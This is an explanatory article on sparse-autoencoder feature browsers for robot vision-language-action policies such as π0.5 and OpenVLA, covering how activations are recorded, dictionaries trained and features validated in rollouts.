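# Interactive tools for inspecting the internal features of robot control policies

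## Robot policies, internal features and the language-model tools they borrow from

A robot policy is the rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Engineers wrote this rule themselves for older robots, but in many recent ones a neural network learns it from recorded demonstrations. The result is a few billion numbers that nobody can interpret by reading them. Interactive feature tools are meant to help people understand such a network. They break its internal activity into hundreds or thousands of "features", each of which ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as a gripper closing or a bowl coming into view. Users can browse these features beside video of the robot. The two main tools, Dr. VLA from Stanford University and Action Atlas from Case Western Reserve University, both date from March 2026. Their method comes from research on language models, where feature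 browsers are a few years older.

The practical reason for inspecting a learned policy's internal features is that its failures are hard to explain from the outside. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), the paper behind Action Atlas, begins with a policy that puts alphabet soup into a basket on command. When the researchers moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the policy set the soup down on the floor. An engineer would look for a fault in a conventional robot arm by checking its kinematics and control model, but with a learned policy there is at first only more footage of failures to examine.

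### From camera images to motion

These policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Both tools cover π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that is convenient to follow from end to end.

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) joins two 18-layer transformers. A transformer passes a sequence of tokens through a stack of layers, and in each layer a token can take in information from other tokens. A token here is a slot that may hold a piece of a word, a patch of an image or a robot action. The larger transformer is the VLM backbone, PaliGemma, which learned from images and text before its robot training. The smaller one, the action expert, is used only to produce motion and has 300 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the backbone.

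For each decision, an image encoder turns each camera's picture into 256 patch tokens, so three cameras yield 768, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Dr. VLA. The sequence also includes the words of the instruction and the robot's joint positions, which are rounded and written as text. The backbone processes the whole sequence in one pass. The action expert then processes 50 more tokens, one for each future action in the action chunk. Physical Intelligence ran its robots at 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of motion.

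The expert does not write the actions one after another. It starts from 50 random actions and refines all of them together, by a technique called flow matching. During training, the network receives a real chunk $A$ from a demonstration, mixed with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1.$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise and at $\tau = 1$ it is the demonstration. The network learns to predict the velocity $A - \epsilon$, which is the straight line from the one to the other. (Both Physical Intelligence papers print this target with the sign reversed, which does not fit the update rule below; *ScaleVLA* (2026) has the consistent form.) When the robot runs, there is no demonstration to aim at, only the learned velocity $v$, and the expert follows it in small steps given the observation $o$:

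$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v(A^{\tau}, o).$$

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, the model on which π0.5 builds, used a step size $\delta$ of 0.1, so the model takes ten steps to turn noise into a usable chunk. π0.5 also takes ten, but the number of steps and the chunk length can vary. ScaleVLA, which also pairs a backbone with a flow-matching action head, predicts 16 actions in four steps on one common benchmark, and *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a variant of π0.5 that predicts ten actions in a single step. A robot usually carries out only part of a chunk. Swann and colleagues let π0.5 execute five actions, then gave it fresh images and had it predict a new chunk. The successor model used in *π∗0.6* (2025) still has a separate action expert, enlarged to 860 million parameters.

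Information passes from the backbone's tokens to the action tokens but not back, so the backbone runs once per chunk while the expert runs ten times. For the same reason, anything found in the backbone must derive from the images, the instruction and the joint positions, not from the motion that the expert is refining. The backbone may still encode a prediction of that motion, because Black and colleagues also trained it to output actions in a text-like code.

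The published description of π0.5 includes one more stage. Given "clean the bedroom", the model first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up pillow", and the action expert then conditions on that subtask instead of the original command. Outside researchers mostly work without this stage. *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, Hugging Face's documentation for a widely available version, notes that Physical Intelligence did not release the subtask prediction, so in that version the action expert conditions directly on the original command.

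OpenVLA, an open-source model from 2024 that Swann and colleagues also examined, has no action expert. It is a language model of 7 billion parameters that outputs actions as tokens. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), the designers divided the range of each action dimension into 256 equal bins and gave each bin a token, overwriting the 256 least used entries in the language model's vocabulary. Each control step takes seven tokens in a row, which *SCALE* (2026) lists as movement along three axes, rotation about three axes, and the gripper. A slight shift to the left is one token out of 256, and the model picks it the way a chatbot picks its next word. Standard language-model training therefore works unchanged, but a later version, OpenVLA-OFT, replaced the bins with continuous values.

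### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

In a transformer, each token has a vector, a list of numbers, that passes through the layers from bottom to top. Each layer reads this vector and adds the result of its computation to it. The running vector is called the residual stream. It is 2,048 numbers wide in π0.5's backbone, 1,024 in π0.5's action expert, and 4,096 in OpenVLA. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, a snapshot taken after layer 5, for example, includes the contributions of all the layers up to that point. This makes the stream a natural place to inspect.

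Trying to interpret one of the 2,048 numbers by looking for what the moments when it is high have in common tends to fail. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an illustrated introduction from Google, explains that a single position in the vector typically responds to many unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network needs to represent more concepts than it has dimensions and so packs them in at overlapping angles. A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The overlaps do little harm as long as few concepts are active at any moment. On this account, each concept is a direction spread across many of the numbers, and each number contributes to many concepts. The whole method rests on superposition, which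 remains a hypothesis.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on recorded snapshots of the stream after the policy is finished. Its encoder turns a snapshot into a list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero strength by a direction from a learned dictionary and sums the results to approximate the original snapshot. The SAE is trained to make this approximation close while using few nonzero strengths. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature. In an invented example, a snapshot from the moment a robot grasps a mug might consist of a large amount of "gripper closing", some "mug in the wrist camera", a little "near the end of the task", and a small remainder that the dictionary fails to capture.

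The researchers supply no list of concepts, so the features are numbered directions without names, and someone has to work out names like those in the example above afterwards. The dictionary may also be smaller than the theory suggests. Hussein and colleagues describe a list of strengths longer than the original vector, to make room for the surplus concepts, but Swann and colleagues kept the two the same length. A dictionary of that length can still help, since each direction can combine several of the original numbers, but it cannot tell apart more concepts than the stream has dimensions.

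Swann and colleagues trace the current form of the method to Bricken and colleagues, who extracted more than 4,000 interpretable features from a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The features they found included one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which they could use to steer the model's replies.

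### The feature page for a language model

A dictionary with thousands of unnamed entries is of little use without a way to search them. The best-known tool for doing this with language models is Neuronpedia, an open-source site created by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. Users can now search more than 50 million features and similar directions from models by Google, Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and others. The site's front page lists no robot policies.

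Each feature has its own page with a permanent link. The main part of the page is a list of top activations, the passages of text on which the feature fires most strongly. The page also shows the top logits, which are the output words the feature makes more likely, and the activation density, which shows whether the feature is rarely or nearly always active. Readers can type a new sentence into a test box to see whether the feature responds. For example, if a feature seems to be about Shakespeare, a reader can enter a line of Marlowe and find out in a second or two whether it is really about Elizabethan drama.

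The page also has a short label, usually written by another language model. Hussein and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to collect examples on which the feature fires, give them to a standard language model, and ask what they have in common. Users can then search the collection by typing a phrase to get the features whose labels are closest in meaning. The labels are guesses, because the labelling model is given only the examples selected for it, and a description that fits the strongest twenty may fit the next thousand badly.

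Users can test these guessed labels by steering. They turn a feature's strength up or down, the decoder builds an altered snapshot, and the language model continues from there. The demonstration by Hussein and colleagues uses a feature for cats and lets the reader compare the model's replies before and after the change. If the label is right, turning the feature up should make the model mention cats more.

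### What changes when the network drives a robot

Dr. VLA and Action Atlas apply this arrangement to VLAs, and much of it still applies. The SAE works the same way whether its snapshots come from a chatbot or a robot policy, but the parts around it are harder to carry over.

The evidence for a language-model feature is text, and a reader can get through twenty sentences in a minute and see what they share. The evidence for a robot feature is video, and a single frame is seldom enough. Swann and colleagues therefore changed the standard for calling a feature interpretable. The feature's rise and fall over time must line up with an identifiable event in the robot's movement or an identifiable visual state, both within an episode (one complete recorded attempt at a task) and across episodes. This makes timing part of the evidence, which it rarely is for text. For example, a feature that fires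 briefly at every grasp and one that stays on throughout one particular episode could easily have the same strongest frame.

Video is also ambiguous because each frame shows several things at once. When a gripper closes on a mug, the mug fills the wrist camera, the arm is low, and the hand is over a particular spot on the table. Any of these might drive the feature. Sentences are ambiguous too, but a large body of text will usually contain the same word in many other settings, which resolves the ambiguity. Robot recordings are far less varied. Grant and colleagues point out that in the data behind these policies, an object and its position during training vary together, so no single learned feature can separate the two. A feature that appears to represent soup may instead represent the place where the soup always stands, and more examples from the same recordings will not show which interpretation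 is correct.

Top logits have no direct counterpart in π0.5's action expert, because it has no output vocabulary. It outputs 50 rows of numbers, with ten rounds of refinement between a feature and the motion it may influence. The backbone is a partial exception. Häon and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Swann and colleagues, compared internal directions of VLAs with the word vocabulary and sorted them into groups such as "faster" and "slower". OpenVLA does have a vocabulary for its actions, but a token that stands for the 140th bin of sideways movement explains little.

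Small errors also matter more in motion than in language, where a chatbot can usually choose a near-synonym without spoiling the sentence. Grant and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's internal activity with the SAE's reconstruction of it, without any steering, and success fell to zero at every layer except the last. They attribute this to small reconstruction errors that push actions into the wrong discrete bin. The result concerns the original OpenVLA and should not be generalised to policies with continuous outputs, but it shows that an SAE can appear accurate and still ruin the behaviour it is meant to explain.

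Robot policies differ most from Neuronpedia in how a label is tested. On Neuronpedia, a user can test a label by typing one sentence. A similar test for a robot could feed the policy stored camera frames and compare the chunk it predicts with the feature turned up to the chunk it predicts with the feature unchanged. But that comparison covers only a second of motion. Once the arm moves differently, the cameras record different images and the next chunk depends on those, so the stored frames no longer apply. Testing whether a feature means "hover above the object" requires letting the altered policy control the robot for long enough to hover. An episode in which the policy drives the robot is called a rollout, and Grant and colleagues treat rollouts as the ground truth for every claim they make about mechanism. Their study used more than 420,000 rollouts. Running that many on physical arms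 isn't feasible, which is one reason so much of this research happens in simulation.

### LIBERO and DROID

Both groups use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a white mug on a plate, or turning on a stove and setting a moka pot on it. The version they use has four suites of ten tasks each: Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-10, which Grant and colleagues also label "Long". The suites differ in how much the scene reveals about the task. In Object the scene often suggests what to do, but in Goal it fits several tasks, so the policy needs the instruction.

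DROID is a collection of real recordings, made with Franka Panda arms in many different surroundings. The full set has about 75,000 episodes. Swann and colleagues drew 2,000 of them at random for their analysis and deliberately kept 250 failed attempts, a kind of data that robotics researchers seldom study. Their figures for the two collections are these:

| | LIBERO | DROID (sample) |
|---|---|---|
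| Origin | simulation | real robots |
| Episodes | 1,693 | 2,000 |
| Distinct tasks | 40 | 1,545 |
| Timesteps | 273,465 | 567,088 |
| Mean episode length, in timesteps | 161.5 | 283.5 |
| One action | hand movement in six dimensions, plus gripper | seven joint positions, plus gripper |

(Elsewhere in the same paper the count for LIBERO is 130 tasks; 40 is the number in the four suites that supplied the recordings, and Grant and colleagues work with the same 40.)

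The contrast in variety is larger than the table shows. All ten tasks in the Spatial suite share one base scene, as do all ten in Object, so LIBERO has roughly 20 visual environments in total. DROID has nearly as many distinct instructions as the sample has episodes. This variety can make training harder. *OpenVLA* initially included DROID in its training data but dropped it for the final third of the run because the model still predicted DROID's actions poorly.

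Physical Intelligence has released one version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO and another on DROID, and Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on both. LIBERO is a simulator, so a user who suspects that a feature means "carry the object to the goal" can increase its activation, restart the task and watch what happens. DROID contains recordings from kitchens, offices and cluttered desks, which let a user check whether a feature keeps its apparent meaning across rooms. However, recordings do not respond to the policy's actions, so testing a DROID feature in a rollout requires a physical arm.

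## Turning recorded robot activity into a dictionary of features

The LIBERO and DROID recordings contain images, instructions and robot positions, but not a policy's internal activity. To collect that, researchers run a policy on such recordings, or let it control a robot, and save the activity of one layer at every timestep. They then train a sparse autoencoder on the saved vectors. The features a user later browses depend heavily on how these two steps are done, and Dr. VLA and Action Atlas differ in several of the details.

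### Recording a layer

Both groups record activity with hooks, which are short functions that a programmer attaches to a layer. Whenever the layer runs, the hook receives its output and can save a copy or overwrite the output before the next layer starts. Swann and colleagues attached their hooks to the residual stream at the output of complete transformer layers. They recorded layers 0, 5, 11 and 17 of both the backbone and the action expert in π0.5, and five layers in OpenVLA. These layers are spread from the input end of the network to the output end, whereas earlier work on language models mostly used one middle layer or a few neighbouring ones. The main analysis still concentrates on the middle layers.

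The backbone gives one recording per timestep. In the expert, the hook saves activity from only the last of the ten refinement steps, so the SAE never receives any from the earlier steps, when the actions are still mostly noise.

Swann and colleagues make this recording by feeding the policy stored observations from the demonstrations, without letting it control the robot, so the snapshots capture how the policy processes situations that a demonstrator got into. Grant and colleagues record during rollouts and keep only the successful ones for their main comparison of SAE types. An SAE trained on successful rollouts is unlikely to form a feature for, say, the moments after the robot drops a cup, because the recordings contain few such moments.

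The position of the hook needs checking for each model. SmolVLA, a VLA with 450 million parameters, calls the parts of each layer directly and skips the wrapper function around them. A hook on the wrapper would cause no errors but would have no effect on the policy. Grant and colleagues therefore hooked the MLP, one part of the layer, so their SAEs for SmolVLA describe what the MLP adds to the stream rather than the stream itself.

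### The TopK autoencoder

Both groups use a design that Gao and colleagues published for language models in 2024. Call one saved vector $x$. It has $d$ numbers, which is 2,048 in π0.5's backbone. In the version that Swann and colleagues trained, the SAE first puts every vector on the same scale:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x - b - \mu\mathbf{1}}{s}, \qquad s = \lVert x - b - \mu\mathbf{1}\rVert_2 .$$

The vector $b$ starts as the geometric median of the recordings, which is roughly a typical snapshot, and training then adjusts it. Here $\mu$ is the average of the $d$ entries of $x-b$, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and $s$ is the length of $x-b-\mu\mathbf{1}$. The scaled vector $\tilde{x}$ therefore has length one.

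The encoder turns $\tilde{x}$ into a list $z$ of $n$ strengths, one for each feature:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}_k(W_{\text{enc}}\,\tilde{x})\big).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $n$ rows, and multiplying it by $\tilde{x}$ gives each feature a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. ReLU then sets any remaining negative scores to zero. Swann and colleagues list $k = 100$ for the backbone and $k = 64$ for the action expert.

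The decoder rebuilds the snapshot from the strengths and undoes the scaling:

$$\hat{x} = s\,W_{\text{dec}}\,z + \mu\mathbf{1} + b.$$

Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $j$. Every column has length one, so a feature's strength alone determines how much it contributes to the scaled reconstruction.

Older SAEs had no TopK step. *Llama Scope* (2024), a paper on SAEs trained on a Llama language model, describes the earlier method, in which the encoder keeps every positive score and the loss includes an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty encourages the SAE to use few features, but it also lowers the strengths of features that should be active. The researcher can't use it to set the number of active features directly, whereas TopK fixes that number at $k$.

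A small invented example shows the steps. Suppose that the stream has three numbers, that the dictionary has three features, and that $k = 2$. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the scaling and let the encoder rows equal the feature directions:

- A, "gripper closing": (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- B, "object slipping": (0.8, −0.6, 0)
- C, "bowl in view": (0, 0, 1)

The snapshot is (2.8, 3.4, 1.0). Feature A scores 0.6 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 3.4 = 4.4, B scores 0.8 × 2.8 − 0.6 × 3.4 = 0.2, and C scores 1.0. TopK keeps A and C, and the decoder adds 4.4 times A to 1.0 times C to get (2.64, 3.52, 1.0). The difference between the snapshot and this reconstruction is (0.16, −0.12, 0), which has a squared length of 0.04. The squared length of the snapshot is 20.4, so the error is about 0.2 per cent. That error is very low, but the reconstruction has lost all information about the slip.

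Training adjusts the two matrices and $b$ to make the following loss small over all recordings:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{C} + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert \tilde{e}-\hat{e}_{\text{aux}}\rVert_2^2}{C}.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error divided by $C$, the variance of the recordings, which Swann and colleagues compute once at the start. The second term, AuxK, trains features that TopK leaves unused. A feature whose score never reaches the top $k$ has no influence on the reconstruction, so training on the first term alone doesn't change it. Swann and colleagues count a feature as dead when it has not fired for 500 training steps. AuxK takes $\tilde{e} = \tilde{x} - W_{\text{dec}}z$, the part of the scaled snapshot that the active features did not reconstruct, and uses up to 512 dead features to compute an approximation of it, $\hat{e}_{\text{aux}}$. The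 weight $\alpha$ is 1/32, which keeps this term from dominating the training.

In the example, suppose that B is dead and points in a useless direction. The missed part is (0.16, −0.12, 0), so the AuxK term pulls B towards (0.8, −0.6, 0), where 0.2 times B would cancel the error exactly. B would still score lower than A and C on this snapshot, but it could score in the top two on another where the object is slipping badly, and would then be alive again.

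Grant and colleagues use the same AuxK weight and $k = 64$ throughout, but their encoder and decoder share one matrix. They train more than 520 such SAEs across five VLAs.

### Averaging over tokens

A layer holds one vector per token, so a single timestep in π0.5's backbone produces hundreds of them. Saving the image tokens alone, for one layer and the 2,000 sampled DROID episodes, would take

$$768 \times 2{,}048 \times 567{,}088 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 3.57 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes},$$

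with four bytes for each number. This matches the estimate of about 3.5 terabytes that Swann and colleagues give. They averaged all the tokens of a timestep into one vector instead, which brings the same layer down to 4.6 gigabytes.

Saving storage was one reason for averaging each timestep into a single vector. Another was that a timestep pairs one observation with one action, which makes it the natural unit for describing what a robot does, while a single image patch carries little meaning by itself. The averaged vector is also convenient for a browser, since each feature then has exactly one strength per video frame.

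Averaging mainly obscures the instruction. In their recordings, the instruction and other text take up about 21 tokens, next to 768 image tokens, so the words make up less than 3 per cent of the average. An experiment by Grant and colleagues on X-VLA, a VLA with 0.9 billion parameters, indicates how much this can matter. They replaced the instruction with filler words and then, inside the part of the network that processes text, added back the difference that the true instruction makes at each token position. This edit at the first layer was enough for the policy to complete the intended task in 50 of 90 episodes. The policy completed 54 when a per-token SAE first reconstructed the activity. It completed only 14 when they averaged the difference over positions without an SAE, and 2 when they also used a mean-pooled SAE, no better than with a random edit.

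It is unclear how far this applies to the averaged dictionaries for π0.5. In that model's backbone, Grant and colleagues could restore the task with a single direction shared by every instruction token, which should survive averaging better than X-VLA's position-by-position pattern. They did not run the pooled version of the test on π0.5.

Swann and colleagues also tried per-token SAEs on the embedding layer and backbone layer 5. They still merged the 256 patches of each camera image into one vector, which left two image vectors and about 21 text vectors per timestep, or roughly 107 gigabytes per layer for the DROID sample. These features could link words to images in a way that features trained on averaged tokens cannot. One fired on the instruction's nouns but not on its verbs or on either camera image. Another responded to camera images from episodes with pots and lids, and the word it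 responded to most was "pot". A third fired strongly in every episode, and nobody could interpret it.

Most per-token features were harder to interpret than the averaged ones. Fewer than ten per layer showed signs of generality, and these often activated most strongly on "the" or "and". Swann and colleagues call the approach promising and suspect it needs more data. Because they merged the patches, their trials do not test whether a feature can pick out one object in an image.

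### The size of the dictionary

Averaging also leaves less training data. The LIBERO recordings give 273,465 averaged vectors per layer, or about 130 for each of 2,048 features, and neighbouring timesteps in an episode are nearly identical. When Swann and colleagues tried larger dictionaries, many more features died and the rest were about as interpretable as before. They therefore used 2,048 features, equal to the width of the stream, and kept that number for OpenVLA, whose stream is twice as wide.

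Grant and colleagues made their dictionaries four or eight times as wide as the stream, and, as expected, some layers ended up with many features that never fire. In GR00T N1.5, a VLA with 3 billion parameters, the dictionary for the first layer of the action-generating transformer has 12,288 features, of which only 3,654 ever fire. In the last layer of the same transformer, 9,317 do.

The two choices also affect browsing. With 100 of 2,048 features active, about one feature in twenty is on at any moment of a video. The larger dictionaries for π0.5's expert have 8,192 features, of which 64, or one in 128, are active for each token.

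### Putting the reconstruction back into the robot

An SAE can have a low reconstruction error and still lose information the policy needs. Grant and colleagues tested for this in rollouts, using a hook that replaces a layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction. If the SAE kept everything that matters for the behaviour, the robot would succeed as often as it does without the hook.

They compared three kinds of SAE. The per-token SAE reconstructs each token separately. The mean-pooled SAE reconstructs the average over tokens, and the hook writes that reconstruction into every token. The temporal-contrastive SAE also works per token, but its loss has an extra term that rewards similar feature strengths at neighbouring timesteps, following a method that Bhalla and colleagues devised for language. The idea is that a robot's situation changes slowly, so the features should too.

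The table gives the share of LIBERO rollouts that succeeded, averaged over layers. OpenVLA-OFT is the version of OpenVLA with continuous actions. The last column is the per-token reconstruction error as a fraction of the variance, so 0.018 means the SAE fails to reconstruct 1.8 per cent of the variance.

| Policy | No SAE | Per-token | Mean-pooled | Temporal-contrastive | Per-token error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
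| π0.5 (action expert) | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% | 71.5% | 0.018 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% | 46.2% | 0.072 |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 23.5% | 0.008 |
| SmolVLA (action expert) | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 35.1% | 0.002 |
| GR00T N1.5 (action transformer) | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 76.2% | 0.010 |

The mean-pooled result for π0.5 is surprising because the SAE's own error was at most 5 per cent. The explanation is probably that this error measures only how well the SAE reproduces the average over tokens, so it can be low even if the SAE retains nothing about how the tokens differ. Those differences matter in the action expert because each of its 50 tokens stands for a different future action. Suppose that a chunk lowers the hand for half a second and then raises it, and that some direction in the stream is at +1 for the first 25 tokens and −1 for the other 25. The average is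 zero, which an SAE can reproduce perfectly, but writing zero into all 50 tokens erases both the descent and the ascent. According to Grant and colleagues, the averaged activity no longer distinguishes approaching an object from handling it and finishing the task.

The per-token SAEs do not have this problem, but their errors are also a poor guide to how well the policy will perform. X-VLA lost almost half its successes with an error of 0.008, while OpenVLA-OFT kept most of its successes with an error nine times as large. Squared error weights each direction by its size in the recordings, but the later layers may depend strongly on a small direction, like the slipping feature in the toy example. Errors also build up over a rollout, because slightly wrong movements can take the robot to positions that its demonstrations never included.

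Allowing more active features helps per-token SAEs preserve the robot's performance. Grant and colleagues repeated the π0.5 test at expert layers 5 and 11 with other values of $k$. Their counts add up to 109 successes in 240 rollouts through per-token SAEs with $k = 32$, and 205 in 240 with $k = 128$. The second rate, 85 per cent, is practically equal to that of the untouched policy in the same runs. With mean-pooled SAEs, the success rate stayed close to zero at both settings. The larger $k$ improves reconstruction but gives a user four times as many active features to interpret at each token.

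The temporal-contrastive SAEs did worse than the per-token ones on every policy. Feature strengths at neighbouring timesteps were already similar, with a cosine of 0.86 (1 means the same pattern) in the layer the researchers examined. The extra term raised this to 0.997, so the SAE's description of each moment was almost identical to the one before and no longer showed the phase of the movement. The researchers used the published weight for the extra term and did not try a smaller one, which might still work.

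The effect of mean-pooling on π0.5's backbone depends on the layer. In one LIBERO suite, success was zero at layers 0 to 12, 5 per cent at layer 13, and between 60 and 85 per cent at layers 14 to 17. Dr. VLA's clearest features come from averaged activity at layers 5 and 11, both in the range where success was zero. This does not invalidate those features, because Swann and colleagues never overwrite the stream with a reconstruction. They steer by adding a feature's direction to the original activity. But the result means that an averaged dictionary at those layers leaves out information the robot needs to do the task.

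### Adding only the change

There is a gentler way to write a pooled reconstruction back. Grant and colleagues call it residual write-back, and describe it as adding the SAE's edit on top of the original activity. They also remark that it makes no difference for per-token SAEs. A formula that fits both statements is

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + (\hat{m} - m),$$

where $h_i$ is the activity of token $i$, $m$ is the average over tokens and $\hat{m}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of that average. Each token keeps its own departure from the average, and only the average changes. With replacement write-back, by contrast, every $h_i$ becomes $\hat{m}$. If the SAE handles each token separately, $m$ is the token itself, and the two methods coincide.

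This change removed most of the damage from mean-pooling. In single matched comparisons, success rose from 0 to 73 per cent on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2 to 82 per cent on GR00T and from 3 to 100 per cent on X-VLA. Both cases used the same averaged dictionary, so deleting the differences between tokens had caused the robot to fail.

These figures also raise a doubt about the table. Grant and colleagues state that all its mean-pooled results use replacement, and there X-VLA succeeds in 80 per cent of rollouts and GR00T in 83 per cent. But in their direct comparison, the same two policies succeed in only 3 and 2 per cent with replacement, and they write in their introduction that these policies tolerate mean-pooling only with residual write-back. The comparison covers one layer and setting per policy, and replacement may work better at others. If the table's figures for X-VLA and GR00T come from residual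 write-back instead, then much of their apparent contrast with π0.5 is due to the write-back method. The claim that each architecture works best with its own kind of pooling would then be much weaker. Testing π0.5 with mean-pooling and residual write-back would help to decide this, but Grant and colleagues report no result for it.

How activity is written back into the policy matters for every later experiment on features. When Grant and colleagues switch a feature off, they subtract only its contribution and keep the part of the activity that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Otherwise, a rollout might fail because of reconstruction error rather than the loss of the feature.

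### Why the original OpenVLA fails

The original OpenVLA is the extreme case, with no successes at any layer except the last, even though the SAEs that Grant and colleagues trained on it explained 87 to 96 per cent of the variance. The SAEs for OpenVLA-OFT explain a similar share, about 93 per cent on average, but the robot still succeeds four times out of five. Since both policies have 7 billion parameters, Grant and colleagues attribute the difference to the action format.

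The two formats respond differently to a small disturbance. OpenVLA-OFT computes each movement as a continuous number, so slightly wrong activity leads to a slightly wrong movement. OpenVLA picks the bin with the highest score, so a small disturbance often changes nothing, but it can switch the choice when two bins have close scores. The switch hardly matters if the new bin is next to the old one, but it may not be, because the language model treats bins as separate words and its standard training loss penalises a near miss as much as a distant one.

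The mistakes then accumulate, because each of the seven tokens in an action becomes part of the input for the next token. If each token had a 95 per cent chance of being right, all seven would be right only 70 per cent of the time, and mistakes can also build up over the roughly 160 steps of an average LIBERO episode. The last layer is the exception, perhaps because an error there passes through no further layers before the model scores the bins.

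OpenVLA-OFT drops the bins, but it also predicts eight steps of movement in a single pass, so a wrong output does not feed into later ones. Either change could account for the improvement. The finding concerns replacement, so a user can still record an OpenVLA feature and watch it rise and fall beside the video, as Swann and colleagues did.

### How far the features depend on the SAE

An SAE that reconstructs well could still have features that reflect its own training more than the policy. The same vectors can be written as sums of a few directions in many ways, and training starts from random numbers. If training from a second random start produced a different dictionary, a feature's label would describe one SAE and might not describe the policy.

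Swann and colleagues checked this by retraining the SAE for backbone layer 5 on the same LIBERO recordings with several random seeds (seven in their text, six in their figure caption). They plot the five most active features of one episode, and the curves rise and fall at similar times across the seeds. This is encouraging for the features that a user is most likely to look at, but it covers only five of 2,048 features in a single episode, and they don't report how many of the others recur. Even features that are active at similar times could affect the robot differently.

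Studies outside robotics are less reassuring. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) summarises Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs with different seeds learn different features, many of which have no close counterpart in the other dictionary. Li tested whether the counterparts that do exist have the same effect. He trained five SAEs per setting on two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and paired features from different SAEs by the similarity of their directions. He then removed each feature in a pair separately from the encoder's activity and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change caused by removing the first feature.

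At a middle layer of DINOv2, 12 per cent of pairs passed, compared with 41 per cent at a late layer of SigLIP and 70 per cent at a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners, so the agreement that does occur is not due to chance. The shares of features with a passing partner in all four other SAEs were lower, at 8, 33 and 58 per cent respectively.

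Dictionary size seems to matter here. At the same late layer of DINOv2, the share was 41 per cent with 6,144 features and 70 per cent with 3,072. This may favour the small dictionaries in Dr. VLA, but the evidence is indirect, because Li's encoders do not control robots and his SAEs use the older penalty on summed strengths instead of TopK. Nobody has run his test on a VLA. Grant and colleagues compared three seeds and found that rollouts through per-token SAEs always succeeded more often than rollouts through mean-pooled ones. That result does not show whether SAEs trained with different seeds learn the same features, because two dictionaries can both support the behaviour and still divide it into different features.

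Even a feature that recurs across seeds may have been learned before the robot training. π0.5 processes images with SigLIP, which was pretrained on ordinary pictures and captions. To check whether the features came from that pretraining, Swann and colleagues trained an SAE on a SigLIP encoder that had not been trained on robot data, then ran it on one LIBERO episode. Far more features were active at once, and they lacked the short bursts at grasps and placements that appear in the policy's middle layers. Swann and colleagues conclude that the interpretable features emerge during robotic fine-tuning.

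The comparison supports only part of that conclusion. It suggests that the features are unlikely to come directly from the image encoder, SigLIP. But the bursts could have been produced by any of the stages between SigLIP and the fine-tuned policy: PaliGemma's language layers, their training on images and text, or π0.5's general robot training. Recording layer 5 in PaliGemma before any robot training, and again in π0.5 before the LIBERO fine-tuning, would distinguish these possibilities.

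A dictionary can also be specific to the robot and scene it was trained on. Grant and colleagues took an SAE trained on the first layer of X-VLA in LIBERO and applied it to X-VLA's activity in a simulation with a different arm, the WidowX. The SAE explained 99 per cent of the variance in LIBERO but 34 per cent in the WidowX simulation. By the middle layers, the LIBERO dictionaries explained none of the variance in that simulation. A user who moves to a new robot or scene may therefore have to record and train again before any feature page applies.

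## What the tools show and how a user moves through them

After training, researchers have a dictionary of numbered feature directions and a very large table of each feature's strength at every timestep. Dr. VLA and Action Atlas turn such tables into readable pages. Dr. VLA focuses on one layer of π0.5 and shows it moment by moment. Action Atlas covers five policies and devotes more space to named concepts and experimental results.

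### The views in Dr. VLA

The Activation Viewer shows a single episode as a heatmap. Time runs from left to right, aligned with frames from the robot's cameras, and each row shows how strongly one feature fires at each timestep. Only the 50 to 100 strongest features of a layer appear, which keeps the heatmap readable. A user picks an episode, looks for a row with a short bright stretch, and checks the frames to see what the robot was doing at that moment.

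Heatmaps from different layers look quite different. In π0.5, Swann and colleagues found the clearest features in backbone layers 5 and 11. Layer 0 resembles the image embeddings that enter the network, while layer 17 resembles the action expert. In the expert itself, features stay active for whole phases of the movement and switch at the grasps. This is true of both the LIBERO and DROID versions, although the first outputs hand movements and the second outputs joint positions. The DROID heatmaps are denser, and Swann and colleagues suggest that real scenes are more varied and so require more features at once. But both dictionaries allow at most 100 active features per timestep, so the difference may come partly from how evenly activation strength is spread among them.

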